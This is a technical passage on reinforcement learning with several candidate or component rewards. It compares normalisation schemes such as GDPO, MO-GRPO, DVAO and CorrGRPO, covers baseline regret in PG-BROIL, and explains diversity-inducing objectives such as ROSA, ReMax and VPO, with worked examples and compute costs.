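In the second row, candidate 1 never gives more than 1 and candidate 2 never gives less than 10, so candidate 1 is always the worst and the policy optimizes it alone. In the third row, the expected returns are $p$ and $10(1-p)$, which are equal at $p = 10/11$. Making candidate 2's rewards larger therefore helps it under the average objective but hurts it under the worst-case objective, because a few B answers now lift its return above candidate 1's. When candidate 2 is the worst, its gradient is also ten times as large as before.

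### Normalised feature weights

In its Reacher experiment with demonstrations, PG-BROIL rescaled each candidate's vector of feature weights to unit length, so a candidate can't dominate just because all its weights were multiplied by ten.

However, the features are still measured in different units. Over 100 steps in TrashBot, returns range from 0 to 100 for a candidate with all its weight on the white area, but only from 0 to about 8 for one with all its weight on trash.

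Candidate rewards can also still differ by a constant. Suppose every position in TrashBot counts as either gray or white. One candidate weights gray at −0.8 and white at −0.2, and another weights them at −0.3 and +0.3. Both make the same trade-off between the areas, because a step in the white area is worth 0.6 more than a step in the gray area under each. But over 100 steps their totals from these two features differ by 50 whatever the robot does, and this difference can determine which candidate enters the tail.

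### Baseline regret

Brown and colleagues offer another remedy when there is a demonstrator to compare with. They replace the expected return in the objective with baseline regret:

$$\psi(\pi, R) = v(\pi, R) - v(\pi_E, R)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. If only recorded demonstrations exist, scoring them under $R$ gives an estimate of the second term. Despite the name, higher values are better, and a positive value means the policy outperforms the demonstrator.

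A constant added to every total raises the policy's return and the demonstrator's return equally, so it cancels in the subtraction. The demonstrator's return doesn't depend on $\theta$, so subtracting it leaves each candidate's gradient unchanged. The subtraction affects the PG-BROIL weight only by changing which candidates fall into the tail, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has no effect.

Baseline regret leaves differences of scale in place. Suppose answer A is worth 1 under candidate 1 and 0 under candidate 2, and answer B is the reverse. The demonstrator gives each a quarter of the time and otherwise gives a useless answer worth 0 under both candidates, so its return is 1/4 under each. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise has baseline regrets of $p - 1/4$ and $3/4 - p$, and the smaller of these is largest at $p = 1/2$. If candidate 2's rewards are ten times as large, the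 best $p$ rises to about 0.70. The policy still outperforms the demonstrator under both candidates, but its gain is 0.45 under candidate 1 and only 0.05, in the original units, under candidate 2.

Brown and colleagues built a small grid world in which return and baseline regret lead to different policies. The demonstrator walked to the exit over white cells only, so the cost of red cells stayed unknown. With 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0$, the policy trained on return took a shortcut through a red cell, while the policy trained on baseline regret avoided red completely. Two invented candidates show why. The demonstrator walks over six white cells, and so does the long way round:

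| | White costs 10, red costs 12 | White costs 1, red costs 20 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way: return | −60 | −6 | −60 |
| Shortcut (two white cells, one red): return | −32 | −22 | −32 |
| Long way: baseline regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut: baseline regret | +28 | −16 | −16 |

If the objective uses return, the worst candidate heavily penalizes every cell, so the shortest path is safest. If it uses baseline regret, the penalties for white cells largely cancel because the demonstrator incurred them too, and the unfamiliar red cell becomes the main risk. This is useful if the demonstrator had good reasons for avoiding red. But baseline regret also leaves out any loss that the policy shares with the demonstrator. For example, the long way loses 60 under the first candidate, but its baseline regret is 0.

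### Several rewards in GRPO

In language-model training, the problem takes a different form. The rewards are usually known components of one goal, such as a correct answer, the right format and a limited length, rather than rival hypotheses about it. Their weights express priorities, not probabilities. The common practice is to add the weighted rewards and apply GRPO to the total. If answer $j$ to a prompt has the total $R_j = \sum_k w_k r_k^{(j)}$, its advantage within the group is

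$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines a group of two answers scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), the standard deviation is 0.707, and the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the second answer earns both, the totals are (0, 2), but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages stay the same. The policy is therefore reinforced no more strongly for earning both rewards than for earning one.

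GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalises each reward before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the update. Before this batch step, totals of (0, 1) still give ∓0.707, because only one reward varies, but totals of (0, 2) give ∓1.414.

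*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) applies GDPO to continuous rewards for image captions. It criticizes GRPO for giving equal advantages to answers with equal total rewards. But if the rewards are weighted correctly, those answers are equally good and should get equal advantages. A better objection is that GRPO gives the same advantages to two answers with totals of 0 and 1 as to two with totals of 0 and 2, even though the gaps differ. This also happens with a single reward.

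GDPO also fails to separate some answers with equal total reward. If two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer, their normalised values are exact opposites and cancel. This happens when three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues use this example and state that GDPO gives the answers nonzero advantages.

### GDPO's experiments

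Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on a function-calling test averaged 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. The output format was correct in 80.7 percent of cases with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO.

Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages. When this variant was tested, accuracy was 29.3 percent, but the model never produced the correct format. One possible reason is that correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, their rewards differ only in format, and without the division that small difference is not scaled up.

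In mathematics, the rewards were a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives results on AIME, a difficult competition, as accuracy followed by the share of answers that were too long:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
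| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. Both methods shortened the models' answers but made them somewhat less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. On easier tests the accuracy differences were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. In programming, where a third reward was given for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong answers.

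When Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. They attribute this small effect to the length reward being much easier to satisfy than the correctness reward. For GRPO, normalisation may also contribute. If all the answers in a group are wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight.

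Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model, although 12.3 percent of answers were now too long. This conditional reward multiplies the two scores for each response, a non-linear combination that no weighted sum can reproduce.

### Rewards with a large variance

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately, without GDPO's batch step, to stop high-variance rewards from dominating. It proves that, in a large group and with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and GRPO's advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the total's. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. After separate normalisation,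 both correlations are 0.71, or $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor or adding a constant to it then leaves the advantage unchanged.

The first test of MO-GRPO was a choice among 50 options, each with a hidden quality. Three rewards measured this quality with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The test shows that a noisy reward can interfere with learning more precise ones, but because all three rewards favor the same options on average, it doesn't show how MO-GRPO handles conflicting goals.

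The two rewards do conflict in the translation experiments, which train models to translate English into easily readable Japanese and score them on accuracy and readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model replied in simple English and earned a readability score of 0.99. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on accuracy. A separate language model, whose judgments weren't used in training, preferred MO-GRPO's translations to those of the untrained model in 68.8 percent of comparisons, while it preferred GRPO's in 35.6 percent.

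### DVAO and CorrGRPO keep the total

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, also normalise each reward separately, but then weight it by $w_k\sigma_k$, divided by the sum of these products. They describe this as giving more weight to rewards with a stronger signal. In fact, multiplying by $\sigma_k$ reverses the division by $\sigma_k$:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k \cdot \big(r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)/\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l} = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

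The numerator is the same as GRPO's, so the rewards keep their original relative weights and only the scale of the group's advantages changes. The new denominator is at least as large as GRPO's, and much larger when the rewards oppose each other.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same numerator but changes the denominator in a different way. The variance of the total is the sum of all the covariances between the rewards, so a reward with large values can dominate it. In the paper's example with four answers and three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91 percent of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations and divides by the square root of their sum (plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$).

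The table shows the advantage the formulas give the better answer in each pair when the rewards are weighted equally. In the last column, one answer scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and the other scores 0 and 0.9.

| Method | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 | Totals 0.9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| DVAO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
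| CorrGRPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05/$\epsilon$ |

DVAO and CorrGRPO therefore don't fix the case that motivated GDPO. DVAO does fix a different fault in GRPO, which turns a near tie into a full-sized update. CorrGRPO has the opposite weakness. When two rewards are perfectly opposed, their correlations sum to zero, so CorrGRPO divides by a number close to zero. This is an extreme case, and it becomes less likely with larger groups and more rewards.

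Both papers report better results than GDPO. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. Average accuracy on five tests was 25.8 percent before training, 42.2 with DVAO, 39.0 with GRPO on the total reward and 13.4 with GDPO. GDPO's answers were almost always short enough but usually wrong. Separate normalisation can't fully explain this, since a version without GDPO's batch step reached 38.8 percent. Liu and colleagues had found that the batch step made training more stable. Differences in models or implementation may explain the conflict between the two papers.

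Hu and colleagues used seven rewards to train models to write programs. On 228 held-out problems, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1 percent with CorrGRPO, 16.2 percent with GDPO and 15.8 percent with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average over four tests at every model size, though its lead over GRPO was only 0.8 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters.

### Whitening can reverse a reward

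If two rewards rise and fall together, adding them counts their shared variation twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) removes the correlations first. It normalises each reward across the batch and multiplies the resulting vector of scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix. This step, called whitening, produces uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original rewards. The chosen weights then apply to these components.

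The catch is that the weight on an original reward can become negative. With two rewards weighted $a > b > 0$, the policy learns to lower the second one whenever their correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment, the correlation was about 0.98, so the weights became 2.94 and −2.01. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

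In tool calling with three or four rewards, the method achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by just under 4 percent on average. Its accuracy on new problems was no better, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower in the two runs evaluated.

Whitening would be a poor choice for rival hypotheses about one reward. Candidates from the same posterior often agree, which is a reason for confidence, but whitening treats that agreement as double counting. If two candidates had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and their rewards had a correlation above 0.72, whitening would train the policy to do badly under the less probable one.

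### When the weights are probabilities

Normalising each reward separately can also undo weighting by probability. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, if the normalising statistics are treated as constants, training on the sum of separately normalised rewards follows the gradient of $\sum_k (w_k/\sigma_k)\, J_k$, where $J_k$ is the expected return under reward $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is that reward's spread. If $w_k$ is a candidate's probability, its effective weight is proportional to that probability divided by its spread. By contrast, GRPO on the weighted total keeps the ratios between the weights within each prompt, so it is equivalent to GRPO on the average reward.

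Suppose that some rollouts cross the gray region and the others take the detour. Each candidate then produces only two different returns, and normalisation makes the gap between them the same size for every candidate, leaving only the information about which route is better. Crossing is better under three candidates with a total probability of 0.9 and worse under two with a total of 0.1, so the policy learns to cross. It would still do so if the worst bonus were −5 million instead of −500. With the exact CVaR weights from PG-BROIL, the value of $\lambda$ above which the robot crosses falls from 0.986 to about 0.56.

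Whether normalisation is a mistake depends on where the scales came from. A designer who assigns −500 and 50 in the same units means that one outcome is ten times as serious as the other, and normalisation discards that information. But if separately trained reward models have arbitrary scales, the average of their scores has no clear meaning without a common unit, such as the spread of each model's scores.

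GDPO divides each candidate reward by its standard deviation across the answers to a prompt, so a candidate's weight changes from prompt to prompt. With 16 answers and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.25 if one answer differs from the rest and 0.52 if half of them do, so the same candidate counts about twice as much when only one answer differs. Measuring each candidate's standard deviation once, on the starting policy's answers, and using that value throughout training would avoid this. The candidates' relative weights would then be constant, and averaging the candidates would again be the same as training on one reward.

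Normalised advantages also cannot be used to find the candidate under which a policy performs worst. They average zero over every group under every candidate, even if the policy fails completely under one of them. A method that hedges with CVaR or the minimum at the policy level must therefore select the worst candidates before this normalisation, using returns or baseline regrets in a common unit.

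## ROSA: rewarding a set of answers across a distribution of rewards

Like PG-BROIL and the reward-model ensembles, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions) uses several candidate rewards, but to make a policy more varied rather than more cautious. GX-Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published the method in June 2026 in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a prompt leaves open which answer the user wants, the policy should be able to give any of the likely ones.

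### The best of n answers under each reward

For each prompt $x$, the policy writes $n$ answers independently, and a program scores all of them under every candidate reward. Only the highest score under each candidate counts. The objective, which the paper calls ROSA+Max, averages these best scores:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_k P(r_k)\, \max_{i}\, r_k(x, y_i)\Big]$$

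With $n = 1$, this is the average reward. With larger $n$, each candidate is still weighted by its probability, but the objective is non-linear because it takes the best answer.

In the two-answer example, a policy that always gives A scores 0.5 for any $n$. With $n = 2$, a policy that gives A and B equally often produces at least one A in three sets out of four, and at least one B just as often, so it scores 0.75. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ scores $1/2 + p(1-p)$ for $n = 2$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$.

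Worst-case training also leads to the even mix here. Multiplying the second candidate's rewards by ten moves the worst-case policy toward A, but ROSA with $n = 2$ then gives B about 91 percent of the time, because a good B answer now earns more reward. Adding a constant to one candidate's rewards has no effect on ROSA.

The objective suits situations in which someone can pick the best answer and discard the rest without harm. The gray-region task doesn't fit, because a real robot cannot discard a run in which it got stuck. With the task's five possible bonuses and $n = 2$, ROSA's best policy still crosses the region in about 56 percent of runs, because the −500 counts only if both runs cross.

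### From a matrix of scores to an update

To derive the gradient, GX-Chen and colleagues treat the $n$ answers as one large action whose reward is the score of the set. Because the answers are independent, the logarithm of the set's probability is the sum of the answers' log-probabilities. Each answer's gradient therefore gets the set's score as its multiplier. From this multiplier they subtract the score that the set would have had without that answer. The subtracted number doesn't depend on the answer itself, so it reduces noise without changing the average direction. The result is an advantage for each answer:

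$$A_i = \sum_k P(r_k)\Big(\max_{j}\, r_k(x, y_j) - \max_{j \neq i}\, r_k(x, y_j)\Big)$$

The program then changes the parameters in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. If there are too many candidates to score them all, it can draw a random sample for each update.

The table shows an invented matrix of four answers and three candidates. The ordinary advantage is an answer's average reward minus the group's.

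| | Candidate 1 (50%) | Candidate 2 (30%) | Candidate 3 (20%) | Average reward | Ordinary advantage | ROSA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 | +0.08 | 0.15 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.47 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Answer 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | +0.03 | 0 |

Answer 1 beats the runner-up by 0.3 under candidate 1, which has a probability of 50 percent, so it gets 0.15 credit. Answer 3 has the same lead under candidate 2 and gets 0.09. Answers 2 and 4 tie under candidate 3, so removing either would change nothing and neither gets credit. Training on the average reward would make answer 3 less likely, whereas ROSA makes it more likely because no other answer scores as high under candidate 2.

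### How reward probabilities become answer probabilities

Suppose the candidate that rewards only A has a probability of 0.7 and the one that rewards only B has 0.3. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ then scores $0.7\,(1-(1-p)^n) + 0.3\,(1-p^n)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

With $n = 2$, the best policy gives A 70 percent of the time, which matches the candidate's probability. With $n = 3$ the share falls to about 60 percent, and with $n = 16$ to 51 percent. A larger set is likely to contain an A anyway, so the policy can give B more often.

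For any number of candidates, each rewarding one distinct answer, the paper's Proposition 4.2 gives the best probability of answer $i$ as

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{(k-1)\,P(r_i)^{-1/(n-1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(r_j)^{-1/(n-1)}}$$

The candidates are ordered from most to least probable, and $k$ is the largest number for which $p_k$ is positive. The policy never gives the answers after the $k$th. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $n = 2$, the best policy gives the first answer about 67 percent of the time, the second about 33 percent, and never gives the third. With $n = 4$, the shares are about 51, 38 and 11 percent. ROSA therefore needs a larger set to cover unlikely candidates.

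According to the abstract, ROSA obtains diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This is true if the candidate rewards are equally probable and each rewards one answer. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, however, a single answer from the 70/30 policy earns 0.58 on average, while always giving A earns 0.7.

The idea that reward uncertainty can justify a random policy predates ROSA. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give the example of a doctor who doesn't know which illness a patient has. If a treatment fails, the patient returns and the doctor tries again. If treatment $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and the doctor picks it with probability $\pi_i$ at each visit, the expected number of visits is $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$. This is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best policy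 is the same 60/40 mix as ROSA's with $n = 3$, and a cure takes 1.9 visits on average. Always prescribing the likelier treatment would leave 30 percent of patients uncured. Randomness helps here because the policy has no memory of earlier attempts. A doctor who remembers the first visit can start with the likelier treatment and switch if it fails, which takes 1.3 visits on average.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) explains why it helps to add an entropy bonus, a common extra reward for randomness. It proves that training with this bonus also maximizes a lower bound on the return when an adversary picks the reward from a certain set. The drawback is that the resulting policy gives even very bad answers some probability, whereas ROSA's optimum gives zero probability to any answer that gets no reward under any candidate reward function.

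Another common approach multiplies each answer's reward by how much the answer differs from the others in its set. Eight identical correct answers score 0 in total, while four correct and four wrong ones score about 2.3. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this kind of bonus can reward a policy for giving wrong answers.

### Why a large set slows learning near the optimum

If the candidates are equally probable, the best policy is the same for every $n \ge 2$, but the speed of learning depends on $n$. In the one-answer-per-candidate case, an answer gets credit only if it is the only one of its kind in the set. When the policy gives A and B equally often, half of all sets of two contain one A and one B, but only about one in 2,000 sets of 16 contains exactly one A or exactly one B. In all the other sets, every advantage is zero.

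The objective itself is also nearly flat there. With $n = 16$, a 70/30 split already scores 0.998 out of a possible 1. With $n = 2$ it scores 0.71, noticeably below the best possible 0.75. For $m$ equally probable candidates, the second derivative of the objective at the optimum, with respect to any one answer's probability, is

$$-\frac{n(n-1)}{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-2}$$

The paper's lemma omits the division by $m$, but this doesn't affect the choice of $n$. The curvature is greatest when $n$ is near $2m$. With four candidates, it is about 56 times as great at $n = 8$ as at $n = 32$. The paper therefore suggests choosing $n$ from 2 to just under $2m$.

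A second version, ROSA+Softmax, replaces the maximum with a weighted average that gives better answers more weight. A set of eight answers scores 0.28 if one is correct, 0.48 if two are and 0.73 if four are, so a second correct answer still raises the score.

### Experiments with opposed and varied preferences

The first experiment uses two opposed rewards. A small three-layer transformer reads three integers and writes five more. The first reward is +1 if all five have the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. The second reward is the negative of the first, so the average reward is 0 for every answer, and ordinary policy gradient learned nothing. A diversity bonus that multiplies the reward didn't help either. Both versions of ROSA learned to give answers of both kinds, so a single answer satisfied a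 given preference about half the time, and several samples usually included both kinds. This was with $n = 16$ and two candidates, well outside the theory's recommended range.

The cautious objectives from earlier sections would fail here too. The response-level minimum is −1 for an all-even or all-odd answer and 0 for a mixed one, so maximizing it would train the model to give mixed answers, which satisfy neither preference. The policy-level minimum is at most 0, and a policy that gives only mixed answers already reaches that.

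The second experiment trains Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. Each of four rewards is 1 if the answer is correct and its length is in a certain range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. The average reward is the same for a correct answer of any length. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA's policy produced answers in all four ranges. Its overall pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct, was as high as with ordinary training. The paper shows these results as curves, without exact scores.

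The variety that ROSA produces depends on what the rewards measure. For example, the paper shows two answers to the problem of evaluating $(1+2i)6-3i$, one with 196 characters and one with 4,245. The long one repeats the same short calculation several times, with general remarks about complex numbers in between. It satisfies the length reward but explains little more than the short one.

Another test uses six reward curves with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each curve favors a different number as the answer to a numerical input. GX-Chen and colleagues describe ROSA's policy as covering the curves in proportion to their probabilities. With the experiment's $n = 8$, Proposition 4.2 predicts slightly more even shares where the curves are far apart, with about 25 percent for the curve with probability 0.3, 20 percent for each curve with 0.2, and 12 percent for each with 0.1.

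### Eight judges, some of them wrong

The last experiment compares ROSA with the ensemble rules. Each MATH problem has eight judges, and each judge scores an answer 1 if it matches that judge's target and 0 otherwise. Depending on the setting, six, three or one of the eight judges have the correct target, and the training algorithm has no information about which ones. ROSA was more robust than ordinary policy gradient, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Its policies also had a higher pass@$k$ on AIME 2025, a harder competition not used in training.

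The two ensemble baselines were unlikely to work in this setup. No answer can match both a correct and an incorrect target, so the minimum score across judges is 0 for every answer and gives no training signal. If a share $f$ of the judges approve an answer, its mean minus its standard deviation is $f - \sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is negative whenever $f$ is between 0 and 1/2. With three correct judges out of eight, a correct answer scores −0.11, while an answer that no judge approves scores 0. Training on this score therefore pushes the policy away from correct answers. Coste and colleagues, whom the paper cites for this rule, subtracted a multiple of the variance instead. With any multiple up to 1, a correct answer would still have scored above 0.

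Ordinary policy gradient is the more informative comparison. The paper doesn't specify how the wrong targets were chosen, but if they all differ, three correct judges are enough to make the correct answer the best one under the average reward. In that case, ROSA's better result must come from how training proceeds, since its own optimum would also give some probability to the wrong targets.

### Compromise answers and single answers

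The theory assumes that each reward is 0 or 1 and that each candidate rewards a different answer. Real rewards are often graded, and some answers do fairly well under several candidates. Suppose the two-answer example also has an answer C that earns 0.6 under both candidates. C has the highest average reward, since A and B each average 0.5. ROSA with $n = 2$ gives A and B 40 percent of the time each and C 20 percent. A set of two answers then scores 0.76 on average, but a single answer from the same policy averages 0.52, less than the 0.6 from always giving C.

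*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, every answer the best policy uses must add the same expected improvement to the best of the other $n-1$ draws. In this example, A, B and C each add 0.24. The paper also proves that the objective is concave in the answer probabilities, so it has no local peaks below the global one. This doesn't guarantee smooth training of a neural network, because its parameters affect many probabilities at once.

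Training on sets may therefore not help a user who sees only one answer. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that even with a single reward, an update that raises pass@$k$ can lower pass@1, because the gradients for the two can conflict. In the paper's example, training for pass@5 raises pass@5 and lowers pass@1.

### ReMax: the same objective for exploration

ROSA treats a whole answer as one action, so its theory doesn't cover tasks with many steps. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) extends the same objective to such tasks under the name ReMax, which dates from a 2022 preprint. The goal there is exploration. The payoff of each action is uncertain, the system learns about it by acting, and varied behaviour helps it find the best action sooner. Once the payoffs are known, the best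 policy no longer needs to randomize.

In simulated choices among ten options over 1,000 rounds, ReMax lost about as little reward as two standard exploration methods, UCB and Thompson sampling. Tong and colleagues prove the first bounds on ReMax's loss. With Gaussian payoffs and two draws, the loss is asymptotically as small as possible if no two options have the same average payoff. In their simulations, more draws did not steadily reduce the total loss.

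In tasks with many steps, trying several actions from the same state would require resetting the environment. ReMax instead uses a learned estimate of the return from each action. It sorts these estimates to compute how much an action is expected to improve on the best of the other draws. The formula also works for a fractional number of draws. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, ReMax with 1.2 draws reached 11.87 percent of the maximum reward. A comparable version of PPO reached 9.31 percent without an entropy bonus and 11.85 percent with one.

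These results provide little evidence about reward uncertainty, because the experiments used a single changing estimate of returns instead of an explicit distribution. Nishimori and colleagues also show that even when the rewards are fixed, using more than one draw slows convergence and keeps the policy random for longer. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) describes a similar pattern for continuous actions, in which the policy first becomes more random, then gradually settles on the best action.

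### Vector Policy Optimization: answers that can see each other

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward with several components, such as one for each test a program should pass. Its method, VPO, draws random weights for the components, finds the best answer in a set under each weighting, and averages the scores of those answers. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is ROSA's objective with each weighting as a candidate reward.

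VPO differs mainly in that its policy writes the answers one after another in a single text, so it can avoid repeating itself. In the two-answer example, it could always write A and then B and earn 1, while two independent draws earn at most 0.75 on average. But VPO gives the whole text a single advantage, so it cannot credit individual answers as ROSA does.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested sets of three answers on reading questions (MuSiQue), mazes, chains of reasoning (EUREQA) and tool calls (ToolRL). The table shows the best reward among 30 sampled answers under one fixed weighting of the reward components.

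| Method | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| Best-of-$k$ training, fixed weights | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Several answers in one text, fixed weights | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks, but best-of-$k$ training with fixed weights achieved much of the same gain on three of them. On the mazes, the untrained model did better than any trained one because it still produced a wide range of routes. Random weights alone didn't help there, since GRPO with a single answer scored 0.432 with both random and fixed equal weights. This fits the identity between averaging over rewards and training on the average reward.

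VPO's advantage shrinks or disappears with fewer samples. On tool calls, the best of three answers scored 0.897 with VPO and 0.921 with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GRPO solved more problems with one sample per problem, but VPO overtook it as the number of samples grew.

VPO also needs reward components that disagree. On UltraFeedback, where five components rank answers almost identically, it matched or did worse than training on a fixed reward. ROSA would have the same problem with an ensemble of similar reward models, because one answer would be best under nearly every candidate reward and a more varied set would increase the reward very little.

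## What the methods cost and how their weights compare

Training against $N$ candidate rewards requires computing more scores than training against one. Some objectives also require more rollouts, because the program has to estimate the reward weights from the same noisy data as everything else.

### The work in one PG-BROIL update

Take a batch of 4,000 environment steps, the default that Javed and colleagues use, and 20 candidate rewards.

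- **Rollouts:** 4,000 steps, as with a single reward.
- **Scores:** 80,000 reward evaluations instead of 4,000.
- **Threshold:** 400 shortfalls, from 20 trial thresholds and 20 estimated returns.
- **Advantages:** 80,000 instead of 4,000. If the advantages rely on a learned value function, each candidate needs its own, which means 20 networks or one network with 20 outputs.
- **Backward pass:** one pass through the policy network, because the program adds the weighted advantages together before it differentiates. Computing 20 gradients and then adding them would give the same update for 20 times the work.

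A single value function for the weighted reward would take less compute than 20, but it goes out of date whenever the weights change. With 20 outputs, the program can reweight them, because values are linear in the reward.

If collecting data is the bottleneck, the extra computation hardly matters. A physical robot that takes ten steps a second needs almost seven minutes for 4,000 steps, while a computer can evaluate a simple reward formula 80,000 times in a fraction of a second. The extra computation can matter much more when each candidate reward function is a large neural network.

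### The shortcut for linear rewards

If the rewards are linear in a few features, as in TrashBot, most of the extra scoring is unnecessary. Let $r_i(s,a) = w_i^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $w_i$ holds candidate $i$'s weights. The return of a rollout is then

$$r_i(\tau) = w_i^\top \mu(\tau), \qquad \text{where } \mu(\tau) = \sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

Once the program has averaged these totals over the batch, it can estimate each candidate's return with one dot product. TrashBot has three features, so 20 candidates take 60 multiplications and 2,000 candidates take 6,000.

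The rest of the update also takes less computation. Once the program has the reward weights $\omega_i$, it can combine the candidates into one vector, $\sum_i \omega_i w_i$, and score every step with that vector. It needs only three value functions, one per feature, for any number of candidates.

Javed and colleagues describe the shortcut for baseline regret, where it saves even more computation. The demonstrations never change, so the program counts their features once and reuses the totals throughout training.

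### BROIL's running time

BROIL collects no rollouts, but its linear program grows with the number of states. Brown and colleagues solved a 60-by-60 grid world (3,600 states) on a laptop in 119 seconds on average. They compare this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size, but that method addresses a different problem, random transitions under a known reward.

More candidates also slow the solver down, since each adds a constraint involving every state-action pair. In the factory problem, Brown and colleagues varied the number of states and the number of candidates separately, up to several thousand of each, and the runs still finished within minutes.

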